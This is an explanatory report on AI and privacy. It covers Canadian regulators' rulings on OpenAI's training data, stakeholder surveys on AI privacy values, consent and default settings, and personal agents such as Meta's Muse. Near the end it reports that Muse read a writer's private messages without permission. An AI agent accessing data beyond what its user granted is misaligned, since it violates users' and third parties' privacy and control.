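The company also promised clearer data exports by November and quarterly reports until it had met all its commitments. It agreed to test a safeguard that would make its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives.

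The masking tool matters most because the federal regulator relied on it heavily. OpenAI reported that the tool found 98–99% of the personal details in a public benchmark, while wrongly flagging 3–6% of the text it checked. At that rate, it would still miss one or two details in every hundred, leaving many exposed across trillions of words. The company had also trained the tool on a small part of that benchmark, so it may do less well on messier text. Masking names and numbers also doesn't remove other details that can together identify someone.

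### Why the regulators reached different conclusions

The federal regulator called the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but its new measures would solve the problem if it carried them out. The regulator gave three reasons: the tool would reduce the personal information used in training, OpenAI had retired the old models, and the public now knew more about how companies train AI.

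The last reason is troubling. In 2022 people could not reasonably have expected OpenAI to use their posts, so it needed express consent. By 2026 they knew more about the practice, partly because companies had continued it and journalists had reported it. If reasonable expectations simply follow what companies do, a company that starts without permission may later need less of it. The regulator's answer is good for future posts, since people now have more warning, but much weaker for posts from 2010.

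Alberta and British Columbia found the complaint unresolved. Their laws are more specific about consent, and both regulators concluded that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, consent for the text it collected from websites. Filters can reduce the harm but don't provide the missing consent. On this reading, a chatbot trained in the usual way on the public web can't comply with either law, however careful the company is. In the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026), Commissioner Diane McLeod called on legislators to modernise privacy law so that companies could keep developing AI while protecting people.

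Quebec's regulator considered purpose, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, but left consent and retention unresolved. It was more lenient than the other regulators about notices, accepting that OpenAI had properly informed account holders about training, but stricter about default settings. Quebec law requires the most protective setting by default, so the regulator recommended that OpenAI leave training off until a user turns it on. OpenAI's published commitments do not include this change. The regulator also wanted OpenAI to check whether people in its web data had been properly informed, and to leave their data out if in doubt.

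The four regulators shared the same evidence but reached different conclusions, mostly because their laws differ on consent. So the difficulty Mittelstadt described, of turning a broad principle into a specific requirement, remains under legislation, though legislation gives someone the authority to decide and lets others see the reasons for the decision.

The three provincial regulators can issue binding orders, while the federal one can only make recommendations. In May 2026, however, all four made recommendations, even though three of them considered some of the breaches unresolved. None imposed a fine. OpenAI faced three years of questions, a critical public report and a duty to submit progress reports. This is far more than any set of AI principles would have required, but it is a modest penalty for a company that investors valued at hundreds of billions of dollars.

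On 15 June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-36, its third attempt in six years to reform federal privacy law, according to the law firm Fasken (2026). The new law would still rely on consent, but it would allow binding orders and make it easier for individuals to sue. The federal privacy commissioner currently acts largely as an ombudsman, according to another law firm, Blakes. Under the bill, a new commission would enforce the privacy law that applies to businesses.

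*Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reported penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue. CFJC Today reported that fines for the most serious offences could reach C$25 million or 5% of global revenue. The bill was still before Parliament in mid-September 2026.

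## How far the groups differ when compared directly

A team at Vancouver Island University in Canada surveyed parents, teachers, young people and people who work on AI about privacy in AI, with funding from the federal regulator that investigated OpenAI. Such comparisons are rare. Most studies survey one group with questions written for that group, so readers comparing their results can't tell whether the groups disagree or were just asked different things.

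The few direct comparisons show less disagreement about values than one might expect. The groups differ more over how much good comes from using personal data and whether users get enough training in privacy. Disagreement over values matters because better guidance won't help much if engineers care less about privacy than parents do. If both care equally but each expects someone else to do the work, the problem is how to divide responsibility.

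### Parents, educators and AI professionals

Campbell, Barthwal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of the Privacy Concerns in AI Systems for Young Digital Citizens*, analysed answers from 110 parents and educators and 117 AI professionals, about two-thirds of whom were researchers. Participants answered on 1-to-5 scales, and the team averaged the answers to related questions into a score for each topic.

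| Topic | Parents and educators | AI professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data ownership and control | 3.77 | 3.93 | +0.16 |
| Transparency and trust | 3.45 | 3.46 | +0.01 |
| Risks and benefits | 3.81 | 4.39 | +0.58 |
| Education and awareness | 3.41 | 4.12 | +0.71 |
| Parental data sharing | 2.85 | 2.34 | −0.51 |

The team did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, but a rough check is possible. The standard error of a difference between two averages is

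$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups and $s$ is the typical spread of the answers. If $s$ is about one point, which is common on such scales, the standard error is 0.13, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 0.26. So the groups are indistinguishable on data control and on transparency, and probably do differ on the other topics.

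Averages for single questions suggest that education does not matter more to the professionals, although Campbell's team concluded that it does. *Privacy Ethics Alignment in AI* (Barthwal, Campbell and Shrestha, 2025) reports these averages for an enlarged version of the survey, with 127 parents and educators, 146 AI professionals and 151 people aged 16 to 19. The enlarged survey builds on the earlier answers, so it is not independent confirmation.

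| Question | Aged 16–19 | Parents and educators | AI professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over personal data | 4.09 | 4.46 | 4.40 |
| Concern about privacy and ethics | 4.09 | 4.25 | 4.32 |
| Importance of transparency about data use | 4.19 | 4.35 | 4.17 |
| Transparency of current AI systems | 2.41 | 1.96 | 2.12 |
| Benefits of using personal data | 3.87 | 3.50 | 4.53 |
| Own knowledge of AI privacy issues | 3.05 | 3.29 | 4.05 |
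| Whether users get adequate privacy training | 2.93 | 2.50 | 3.79 |

Parents and educators rated the importance of privacy education almost the same as professionals did (4.50 and 4.63). The professionals scored higher on "education and awareness" because they knew more and were much more likely to think that users get enough training. The two groups were about equally concerned about privacy, and they differed on "risks and benefits" only because the professionals saw more benefit. All three groups wanted control and transparency, and all thought that current AI systems offer little transparency.

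These figures warrant considerable caution. The team recruited unpaid volunteers through flyers, emails, personal networks, LinkedIn and Reddit, so the sample probably over-represents people who already had views about AI and privacy. Only 13 young people took part in the first survey, too few to analyse, so the paper has no results from young people even though it is about their privacy. It also gives the number of valid responses from professionals as 100 in the abstract and 117 in the text.

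The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Each group had its own questionnaire, so the answers may not be comparable. The published list describes one question as being about the "feasibility" or "comfortability" of implementing data controls. Barthwal and colleagues reported the answers as comfort with sharing personal data, on which professionals averaged 3.79 and young people 2.83. But an engineer can think privacy settings are feasible to build without being comfortable sharing her own data. They also treated a question about whether more transparency would improve users' trust as a measure of trust in AI systems, and their conclusion that young people trust AI less than adults do rests on that question.

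The team also reversed the professionals' answers about risks and benefits to line them up with the other groups' answers. On a five-point scale, a reversed 4.53 corresponds to an original 1.47, so the finding that professionals see the most benefit depends on the reversal being correct. Pew's much larger survey, described below, found a similar pattern, which makes an error less likely.

Some of the scores are unreliable. The "risks and benefits" score had a reliability of 0.07, where researchers usually look for about 0.7. This is unsurprising, since a person can be very worried about AI and also see great benefits in it. One of the three questions on transparency fell well below the team's own threshold for belonging to its topic.

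### What people wrote in their own words

*Toward Ethical AI* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2025) also sorted answers to the first survey's open questions into themes. Parents, educators and professionals all mentioned data breaches, misuse, excessive collection and profiling. One participant wrote, "Once data is shared, there's no going back." Parents wrote about their children and educators about their students, while professionals wrote about weaknesses in large systems.

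The groups differed more clearly on benefits. Parents and educators valued lessons adapted to each child. Professionals also mentioned medical research, climate modelling and solutions to other large problems, which Shrestha and Joshi did not record for either of the other groups. An engineer who expects data to lead to a medical discovery is likely to accept more collection than a parent who expects it to lead to a better maths exercise.

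The groups proposed many of the same remedies. People in every group asked for clear explanations of data use, for anonymisation, and for systems to collect only the data they need. Educators suggested audits and professionals suggested independent review boards, both of which would let someone outside the project question it. However, Shrestha and Joshi did not count how many people raised each theme, so one person's answer may carry as much weight as thirty people's. Some participant numbers also appear under two groups. Participant 45 is an AI professional in one passage and a parent in another, perhaps because the questionnaires were numbered separately or because some professionals have children.

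The same university team later drew a much stronger conclusion. *Ethical AI for Young Digital Citizens* (Shouli, Barthwal and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with no new survey, describes a "fundamental misalignment" in which young people want autonomy, parents want protection, and professionals focus on efficiency and compliance. The team's own survey averages fit this poorly, since professionals rated control over personal data almost exactly as highly as parents and educators did. The labels may describe what each group talks about most, which depends partly on its role, as when developers think about compliance because it is part of their job.

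### Which values people put first

When people rate values one at a time, nearly everyone rates nearly everything as important. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) made people choose between values instead. They gave identical questions and definitions to three American groups: 743 people matched to the census, 755 online workers of the kind who label data for AI systems, and 175 AI practitioners. Removing people who failed attention checks left 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

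Participants first picked the five most important of 12 values. In the census-matched group, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. So the practitioners did not favour technical performance over ethics, contrary to a common complaint about engineers.

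But AI practitioners did rate privacy and accountability as less important when judging particular systems, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. After allowing for differences in gender, ethnicity, politics and other characteristics, their ratings were 0.08 lower for privacy and 0.10 lower for accountability, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. That would be about a third of a step on the original five-point question. Privacy ratings fell by the same amount, 0.08, when the system recommended films instead of assessing loans.

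Finally, participants had to choose between conflicting values. One question said that collecting less sensitive data might make a system's predictions less accurate, and asked whether its developers should put privacy or accuracy first. Most people in all three groups chose privacy, and the practitioners' answers did not differ detectably from the public's. Support for privacy was weaker for a system that diagnoses disease than for the bank's system. People are most willing to give up some privacy for a better answer in medical cases like the woman's question about multiple sclerosis, which has to be weighed against her partner's confidentiality.

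Practitioners may therefore value privacy somewhat less in general, yet they choose the same way as everyone else when they must pick between values. The practitioner sample is the weak point, because Jakesch's team recruited 156 of the original 175 through an open call on Twitter and the rest through mailing lists at one large technology company. People who answer a call for a survey on AI ethics are probably more interested in ethics than their colleagues, so the true difference could be larger. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents, also points out that the survey did not show why anyone preferred one value to another.

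An earlier survey by Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, collected 99 responses from 20 countries between September 2021 and April 2022 on 21 ethical principles and 15 obstacles to applying them. Across all respondents, the most widely endorsed principles were transparency (77.8%), accountability (71.7%) and privacy (69.7%). The comparison between groups covers only 52 practitioners and 29 "lawmakers". The lawmakers were probably mostly practising lawyers, since about that many respondents gave law as their role, so the survey is weak evidence about the views of legislators or regulators.

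Khan's team ranked the principles for each group by the number of people endorsing them, then measured how well the two rankings agreed with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of principle $i$ and $n$ is the number of principles. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1. The result was 0.819 for principles and 0.628 for obstacles, so the groups agreed strongly on what matters and moderately on what gets in the way.

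Most of the specific disagreements that Khan's team highlighted are small when the groups' endorsement rates are compared. For example, 21 of the 29 lawyers (72%) and 39 of the 52 practitioners (75%) endorsed fairness. Lawyers ranked it fifth and practitioners ranked it seventh, which the team attributed to practitioners' limited understanding of it. But it ranked lower among practitioners only because they endorsed other principles even more. Privacy won support from 79% of lawyers and 83% of practitioners, and accountability from 83% and 85%.

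### Who should act, and whom people trust to do it

Khan's list of obstacles included the lack of bodies to monitor AI ethics, which practitioners ranked second (87%) and lawyers fifth (79%). The difference could easily be due to chance in a group of 29, but it gives no support to the idea that practitioners resent outside supervision. It also fits Klymenko's interviews, in which many developers wanted better rules.

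The largest direct comparison is Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and contacting those who lived in the United States.

| | US adults | AI experts |
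|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| Think AI is more likely to benefit than harm them | 24% | 76% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The experts were over four times as likely as the public to be excited about AI and three times as likely to expect to benefit from it, but just as likely to want more control. They were also less worried in general, with only 15% more concerned than excited about AI, against 51% of the public. Still, 56% of the experts and about six in ten of the public worried more that the government would regulate too little than that it would go too far. Sixty percent of the experts, and a larger share of the public, were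 highly concerned about data misuse. The Vancouver Island professionals were more hopeful than the parents and educators, but about equally worried.

Experts' confidence in companies differed strongly by employer. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the same study, found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies, against 39% of those in the private sector. The two groups had similar views of the government. People who work in industry may learn that companies take more care than outsiders think, or they may become reluctant to criticise their employers. People who already trust companies may also be more likely to join them. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

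The division over trust in companies may affect views on who should act more than the one between experts and the public. People who trust companies can reasonably leave privacy to internal safeguards, while those who don't will want a regulator. Barthwal and colleagues reported a similar contrast. Parents and educators called for regulation and better education, while AI professionals tended to describe privacy risks as technical problems that better security could solve. The study drew on selected written answers, 12 interviews and two focus groups. Only three interviewees worked on AI, and none were young people.

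Pew's expert figures describe only the people who replied, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole population of AI experts and the centre therefore could not weight them. The conferences covered ethics, policy and social science as well as engineering, so many of these experts have probably never had to choose a retention period or a default setting.

### Parents, teachers and AI tutors

In schools, another question is who may decide for someone else. In the enlarged Vancouver Island survey, parents and educators rated parents' rights over their children's data at 3.39, while people aged 16 to 19 rated them at 2.52. The exact gap is doubtful because the team had swapped two questions around to match the groups, but the disagreement is easy to believe.

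In *Would You Want an AI Tutor?*, Fuligni, Dominguez Figaredo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies of attitudes to language models in education. Of these, 82% included students, 32% included teachers and none included parents. The team then held focus groups with 27 university teachers in North America and Europe and 24 American parents of schoolchildren. The two groups raised very similar concerns, including inconsistent rules and people not being consulted.

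One university teacher mentioned that a student who pastes a CV into a chatbot also discloses their flatmates' address. The flatmates are in the same position as the partner whose diagnosis the woman typed in. The organisers had just prompted participants to think of such people by showing a video about identifying everyone an AI tool affects, but the example still shows that the problem is easy to see once someone raises it.

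Many parents said schools had told them about AI tools only after adopting them, or not at all. One thought the decision had "been made already" by the time the school brought parents in, but another had given consent and followed the whole process. Outside scrutiny can change such decisions. In 2024 New York City's schools withdrew a $1.9 million proposal for an AI reading tutor after the city comptroller, who audits public spending, intervened over unresolved concerns about student privacy and governance. By then more than 46,000 students had reportedly used the tutor.

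The university teachers found accountability hardest to apply when grading. In Bovens's terms, a teacher should be able to explain a mark to the student, and the student should be able to challenge it before someone who can change it. AI makes both harder. A teacher may not know how much of an essay came from a chatbot, and a student who used one may get a better mark than a student who did not. "How do I ensure that's fair," one teacher asked.

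The same duty applies to teachers' own use of AI. A student at Northeastern University in Boston filed a formal complaint after finding course materials that appeared to come from ChatGPT, although the syllabus banned unauthorised use of AI. The university rejected the complaint, but the student had a procedure for demanding an answer, which parents who learn of an AI tutor by chance may not have.

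### What a sound comparison would need

A better study would ask every group the same questions, as Jakesch's team did, and test beforehand that a parent and an engineer understand them the same way. Both can answer "Would you let a chatbot company train on your own conversations about your health?", but only the engineer can judge whether data controls are feasible.

A direct comparison would also need larger and more representative samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups, such as 50% against 60%, researchers need about 390 people in each. Pew's survey was large enough, but Jakesch's sample of 140 practitioners and Khan's of 29 lawyers were too small. Recruiting a representative group of developers is difficult because no complete list of them exists. Several companies could let researchers draw names at random from their staff lists, which would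 reach the many engineers who never speak at conferences or answer surveys on social media. Regulators' offices are small enough that researchers could invite everyone there who works on AI.

The choices should carry definite costs. Jakesch's participants knew only that protecting privacy might make a system less accurate, so one person may have imagined a trivial loss and another a dangerous one. Researchers could instead show people pairs of chatbots that differ in privacy protection and in the number of wrong answers per hundred, and ask which they would choose. A standard model for such choices is

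$$\Pr(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_p\,\Delta p \;-\; \beta_c\,\Delta c)}}$$

Here $\Delta p$ is 1 if only chatbot A offers the protection, and $\Delta c$ is how many more wrong answers per hundred A gives than chatbot B. The ratio $\beta_p/\beta_c$ is the number of extra wrong answers per hundred that a group would accept to get the protection. If parents would accept five and developers only one, their values would differ by a known amount. If both would accept three, researchers could rule out a large difference in values and instead ask everyone to divide 100 points of responsibility among the user, the engineer, the company and the regulator.

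None of these surveys asked anyone to choose from the partner's position. A survey could randomly assign half the participants to answer as the person typing and the other half as the person the message describes.

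## Whether using a chatbot means accepting its data practices

A chatbot company could respond to all these surveys by pointing to what people do. ChatGPT had 700 million users by August 2025. Its terms are public, and users can turn off training on their chats or stop using it altogether. The company would argue that people who keep using it have decided the answers are worth the data they give up, whatever they tell researchers.

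Economists call this reasoning revealed preference. People can rate everything as important in a survey, whereas a real choice means giving something up. People can also choose not to use chatbots, and more than a quarter of US adults told Pew that they don't use them and that privacy is a major reason. Those who do use them may well mind the data practices less.

Using a chatbot implies accepting its data practices only if users know roughly what happens to their chats, believe that refusing would make a difference, and can afford another way to get help. Each condition can fail, so there are three rival explanations for why people use chatbots without accepting those practices, namely ignorance, resignation and lack of alternatives. The woman who asked about her partner's multiple sclerosis suspected that the company would keep her message, so ignorance doesn't explain her choice well.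 Lack of alternatives explains it better, since she wanted an answer that evening.

Surveys find people who worry about privacy but use chatbots every day and don't change the settings. All four explanations predict this, but they differ on what would happen if something changed.

| Explanation | Companies explain their practices clearly | An equally good private chatbot appears at the same price | Companies ask a neutral yes-or-no question about training |
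|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Little changes | Few switch | Most say yes |
| Ignorance | Many opt out or share less | Many switch once they understand the difference | Many say no, if they understand the question |
| Resignation | Little changes | Few switch unless they believe the promise | Many say no but doubt that it matters |
| Lack of alternatives | Little changes | Many switch | Many say no |

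More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Someone may be content for a company to train on her recipes but feel she has no choice when she asks about her depression.

### What people type

Chat logs show what people disclose without relying on their memory of it. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) uses WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from people who got free access by agreeing to share their chats. Commercial software detected personal details in over 70% of a sample of 5,000 English conversations, each from a different internet address. Based on GPT-4's topic labels, almost 15% of conversations touched on something sensitive that such software misses, such as sexual preferences or drug use, and about 4% concerned healthcare.

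The 70% figure includes names in stories that users asked the model to write, which may be fictional, and the names of organisations. People who sought out a free service may also have wanted help with things that other services refuse. However, WildChat's creators had already removed some personal details, so the original chats contained more.

The software found these details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Someone who pastes in a letter for translation has probably not considered each name in it. Some users pasted code that still contained access tokens, which work like passwords for online services. Hardly anyone wants to give a stranger a password, so these disclosures look like oversights and are weak evidence of how much people value privacy.

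One feature of the data supports the companies' position, though. WildChat's users had explicitly agreed to share their chats in return for access, and some still wrote about loneliness, their parents' divorce or a quarrel with a girlfriend. If a clear notice were enough to make people careful, their chats should have been more guarded. Mireshghallah and her colleagues leave open whether chatbot users knowingly trade privacy for access or don't realise what companies collect.

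### Pizza and digital wallets

The field experiment that researchers cite most often in support of the privacy paradox involved thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who received a digital wallet. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first version 2017) found that people who say they care about privacy gave up private data quite easily in return for convenience or a small incentive, or after seeing reassuring but irrelevant information.

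The World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017) describes a study of students whose best-known incentive was free pizza. Susan Athey, one of the researchers, said that people generally seem unwilling to take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy". The study is about as direct as evidence gets for the argument that using a chatbot means accepting its data practices, because the students faced a real choice and the reward was worth a few dollars.

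But the students gave away their friends' email addresses, so the pizza result mainly shows how readily people will trade somebody else's privacy for a small reward. That is close to the partner's problem, but it is weaker evidence of how much people value their own privacy.

The wallet choices are even harder to explain as acceptance. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which one students chose. If a student would have picked a more private wallet had it come first, her choice shows only that she didn't care or notice enough to look further down the list, not that she accepts less privacy. The reassurance result raises a similar doubt. If chatbot users respond as the students did, a line such as "You're in control of your data" may lead them to share more, whether or not the controls do much.

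This is also the closest experiment to a test of privacy defaults in chatbots. No published study seems to have randomly assigned chatbot users to different training settings. Applying a result about a list of wallets to a chatbot's settings takes some extrapolation, but changing a setting in a menu is at least as much trouble as reading to the end of a list.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove has argued that the privacy paradox is a myth. He says a survey measures how much people value privacy in general, while a choice reflects what they think of one risk in one setting, so someone can value privacy and still give a shop their address without contradiction. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) offers some support. The study took 1,000 people from five studies of AI and privacy, including Tran and colleagues' study of ChatGPT users, and asked nine language models to predict each person's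 answers to specific questions about sharing data from facts about their background, experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy.

The best model was right 40.4% of the time, compared with a little over 20% for random guessing. General attitudes alone were often not the best predictor. The models may simply be poor at this task, and the test measured their ability to predict questionnaire answers, not behavior. Still, if general attitudes are a weak guide even to what people say about a particular case, a mismatch between attitudes and behavior is less surprising and gives a company less evidence about whether users consent.

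### Resignation and the lack of alternatives

People may also go along with data collection because they think resisting is pointless. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), Draper and Turow named this state digital resignation. It arises when people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper said this sense of powerlessness could discourage people from acting, alone or together. She left open whether companies create it deliberately.

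Their article proposes a theory and doesn't measure how many people are resigned. The mental health interviews by Kwesi and colleagues show that some chatbot users are. In a larger survey of British users by Malki and colleagues, only 10% thought a company would ignore a request not to train on their chats, yet 93% had not made that request. Disbelief that companies would comply can therefore explain only a small part of why people don't opt out, though resignation about the wider trade in personal data could be much more common. Not knowing about the option explains more of the inaction, but not all of it, since most people in the survey who knew they could opt out had not done so.

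Some private alternatives exist. The software company Proton promises to keep no logs of what people type into its chatbot, and anyone with a good enough computer can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, without sending text to any company. Most people who use a chatbot to tidy up an email could manage with one of these or with no chatbot at all. For the people in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, however, the alternative was a therapist they could not afford. Lack of alternatives therefore better explains why people have the most sensitive chats, where consent matters most, than why they have ordinary ones.

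### What six companies' terms tell users

Accepting a chatbot's data practices means little unless users can find out what those practices are. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the terms of six US developers by taking the steps a very patient user might take. They started from each company's main privacy policy, followed the links, opened an account with each chatbot and collected the documents it presented. This gave them 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025.

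| | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Yes, judging by a notice in the chatbot | Yes, from autumn 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear way to opt out | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trains on teenagers' chats | Inferred | No | Only if the teenager opts in | Inferred | No | Inferred |

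All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, though the evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention the practice. OpenAI keeps chats indefinitely unless the user deletes them, while Meta said only that it would keep information for as long as it needed it.

King's team also reported that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, but this finding deserves more caution than the others. Google trained on chats from people aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. The other three admit teenagers and describe no special treatment for them, so the researchers inferred that these companies probably treat teenagers' chats like everyone else's. The researchers also contradict themselves about Amazon, writing in one passage that it admits teenagers and in their summary of findings that it doesn't.

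King's team set out to learn what companies did with chats and found the terms hard to piece together. For OpenAI, they needed six documents: the main privacy policy, an addendum on data processing and four help pages. Nearly every company described some practices only in secondary documents like these. Companies usually email customers when the main policy changes substantially, but not when a secondary page does, so a user who had read everything could later be out of date without knowing it. The team also cites a 2008 estimate that reading the privacy policies people meet online would take hundreds of hours.

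### What informed consent would require

In medicine, a patient gives informed consent when a doctor has explained the treatment and the patient has understood the explanation and could have refused without pressure. Notice and consent deals mainly with the explanation, and assumes that people understood it and were free to refuse.

King's findings suggest that companies' explanations of their data practices are incomplete. Users' understanding is worse, as the British users' mistakes about deletion and training showed. ChatGPT users can turn off training and keep using the chatbot, but King's team found no clear way to do this at Meta or Amazon, where the only sure way to refuse was to leave. The argument that users could have opted out is therefore fair for ChatGPT but weak for Meta and Amazon.

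Continuing to use a chatbot is therefore not the kind of agreement that could justify a data practice users would otherwise have grounds to complain about. This doesn't mean that most users object, and many might agree if someone explained the practice properly and asked them.

European law already draws part of this distinction. Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act, and a pre-ticked box doesn't count. But King's team found that every company whose policies mentioned the GDPR relied on legitimate interests instead. Since that legal basis doesn't require companies to show that users consented, they shouldn't present users' silence as proof of consent.

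Wording matters too. OpenAI labelled its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King's team regard as an appeal to guilt. The label accurately summarises the company's case for training, but it includes a benefit and omits what users give up.

### An illustration of opt-in and opt-out

The default setting can greatly affect how many conversations a company may use for training. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users who each hold 20 conversations a month, and 5% of them change the default training setting. The company could train on 19,000 conversations a month if training is on by default, but only 1,000 if it is off.

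| Rule | Users whose chats the company may train on | Chats a month |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out: training is on until the user turns it off | 950 | 19,000 |
| Opt-in: training is off until the user turns it on | 50 | 1,000 |

The company gets 19 times as many chats under the opt-out rule, though the users are the same people with the same opinions. If a share $s$ of users change the setting, the ratio is

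$$\frac{1-s}{s}$$

In Malki's survey, 7% of British users had opted out. If the same share changed the default setting under either rule, an opt-out rule would produce about 13 times as much data as an opt-in rule. The two rules would produce equal amounts only if half of users changed the setting.

Fifty people object to training under the opt-out rule, and fifty volunteer for it under the opt-in rule. The other 900 do nothing in either case. A company with an opt-out rule could say that these 900 accept training, and a company with an opt-in rule could use the same evidence to say that they refuse it. Both companies would be treating a default they chose as evidence of what users prefer.

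It is crude to assume that 5% of users would change the setting whatever the default. A company that had to ask for consent would ask prominently, and perhaps offer something in return, so more than 5% would probably agree. Prompting would probably also lead more users to refuse, and the design of the prompt, like that of Anthropic's pop-up, would then have some of the influence on their choices that the default has here.

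### Shared chats in search results

An opt-in rule does not guarantee that people understand what they agree to. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that some of their conversations were appearing in Google's search results. When users created a link to share a conversation, they could tick a box that made it discoverable, and smaller text explained that it might then show up in web searches. OpenAI removed the feature after a public outcry, and a senior security executive there said it had given people too many chances to share things by accident.

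Formally, this was better consent than most training settings provide, because a chat became searchable only if the user made a link and then ticked a box. Some people evidently ticked it without grasping that a stranger could find the chat through a search engine, perhaps because they were thinking about the friend they were sending it to. Others may have known and wanted readers. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many were in each group, and people who were content had no reason to complain.

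The reaction suggests that at least the users who were upset hadn't knowingly accepted the practice, because they objected as soon as they saw the consequence. It also fits what Malki's team found when they described data sharing that led to a worse credit score. A search result containing a user's own words is more concrete than the phrase "your content may be publicly available".

King's team found that Amazon, like OpenAI, let search engines index chats that users of its Nova chatbot had shared, though it removed the user's name. Removing the name would protect the woman who asked about multiple sclerosis better than it would protect her partner, whose name was in the text of her question.

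### Whether people will connect their inboxes

In the autumn of 2026, Meta and OpenAI offered a new kind of product, personal agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf across their other accounts, for example by reading email, booking a table or paying a bill. These products test whether people act on their stated refusals to share data. Tran and colleagues had found that ChatGPT users were unwilling on average to give a chatbot access to their email, even for a subscription worth $200 a month.

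Yet more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, by 21 October, about six weeks after its launch, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’* (Heer, 2026) quotes the journalist Casey Newton's description of an agent that can fill out forms and pay bills for people willing to connect their Google accounts, bank accounts and other services. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand in the first week was so high that Meta asked the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits.

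People can set up Muse without connecting their email, so the number of accounts isn't enough to show the privacy paradox on a large scale. Meta hasn't said how many people connected an inbox. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, told investors that shopping was the main use, which Hutchinson (2026) also reports in *Meta says shopping is Muse’s primary use case*. Shopping needs a means of payment but not necessarily access to email. In a Chinese translation of the call, in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026), Zuckerberg lists connections to email and calendars among the other frequent uses but doesn't say how frequent they are. About a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it on any given day.

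Even if every one of those accounts had a connected inbox, the figure would not contradict the survey. The United States and Canada have roughly 300 million adults, so 10 million is about 3% of them. Tran's participants averaged 25 out of 100 on willingness to share email, and 3% of people could be very willing even with an average that low. Early users of an agent are presumably the people least troubled by what it can see.

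The two situations also differ in what the access is for. The survey offered people a subscription in exchange for data that included their email, whereas an agent needs to read email to provide its service, for example to find a message about a cancelled flight. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient and the information may be the same, but the condition for sharing it differs. Somebody could consistently refuse the first arrangement and accept the second.

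OpenAI's agents, called Dots, are a clearer case of opting in. Each Dot works across the apps that the user chooses to connect, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI launched them on 29 September and opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. One example in its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill, which the agent can do only if it can see the bill. Connecting an account is a deliberate act, unlike leaving a training setting at its default, so the share of users who connect their email would be much better evidence of acceptance than any opt-out rate. OpenAI turned Dots on by default for Enterprise customers, so uptake among them will be harder to interpret.

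An agent may also do things its user hasn't permitted. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, the agent browsed a writer's texts without consent. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how often this happens, but it means that counting the permissions users grant could understate what agents read.

Meta has since given people an option between sharing everything and sharing nothing. They can set up a dedicated address and forward particular messages to Muse (Bell, 2026, *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*). Zuckerberg also promised a version in which even Meta could not read users' content, which suggests that it still could in October. If many people move to these options, the earlier uptake will look less like acceptance of Meta's data practices and more like people wanting the service on whatever terms were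 available.

Inboxes also hold other people's messages. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, points to friends, relatives and contacts whose details could enter the agent's memory. If the woman freely chose to connect her email, the agent could read anything her partner had ever forwarded to her from the hospital, and he would have had no say.

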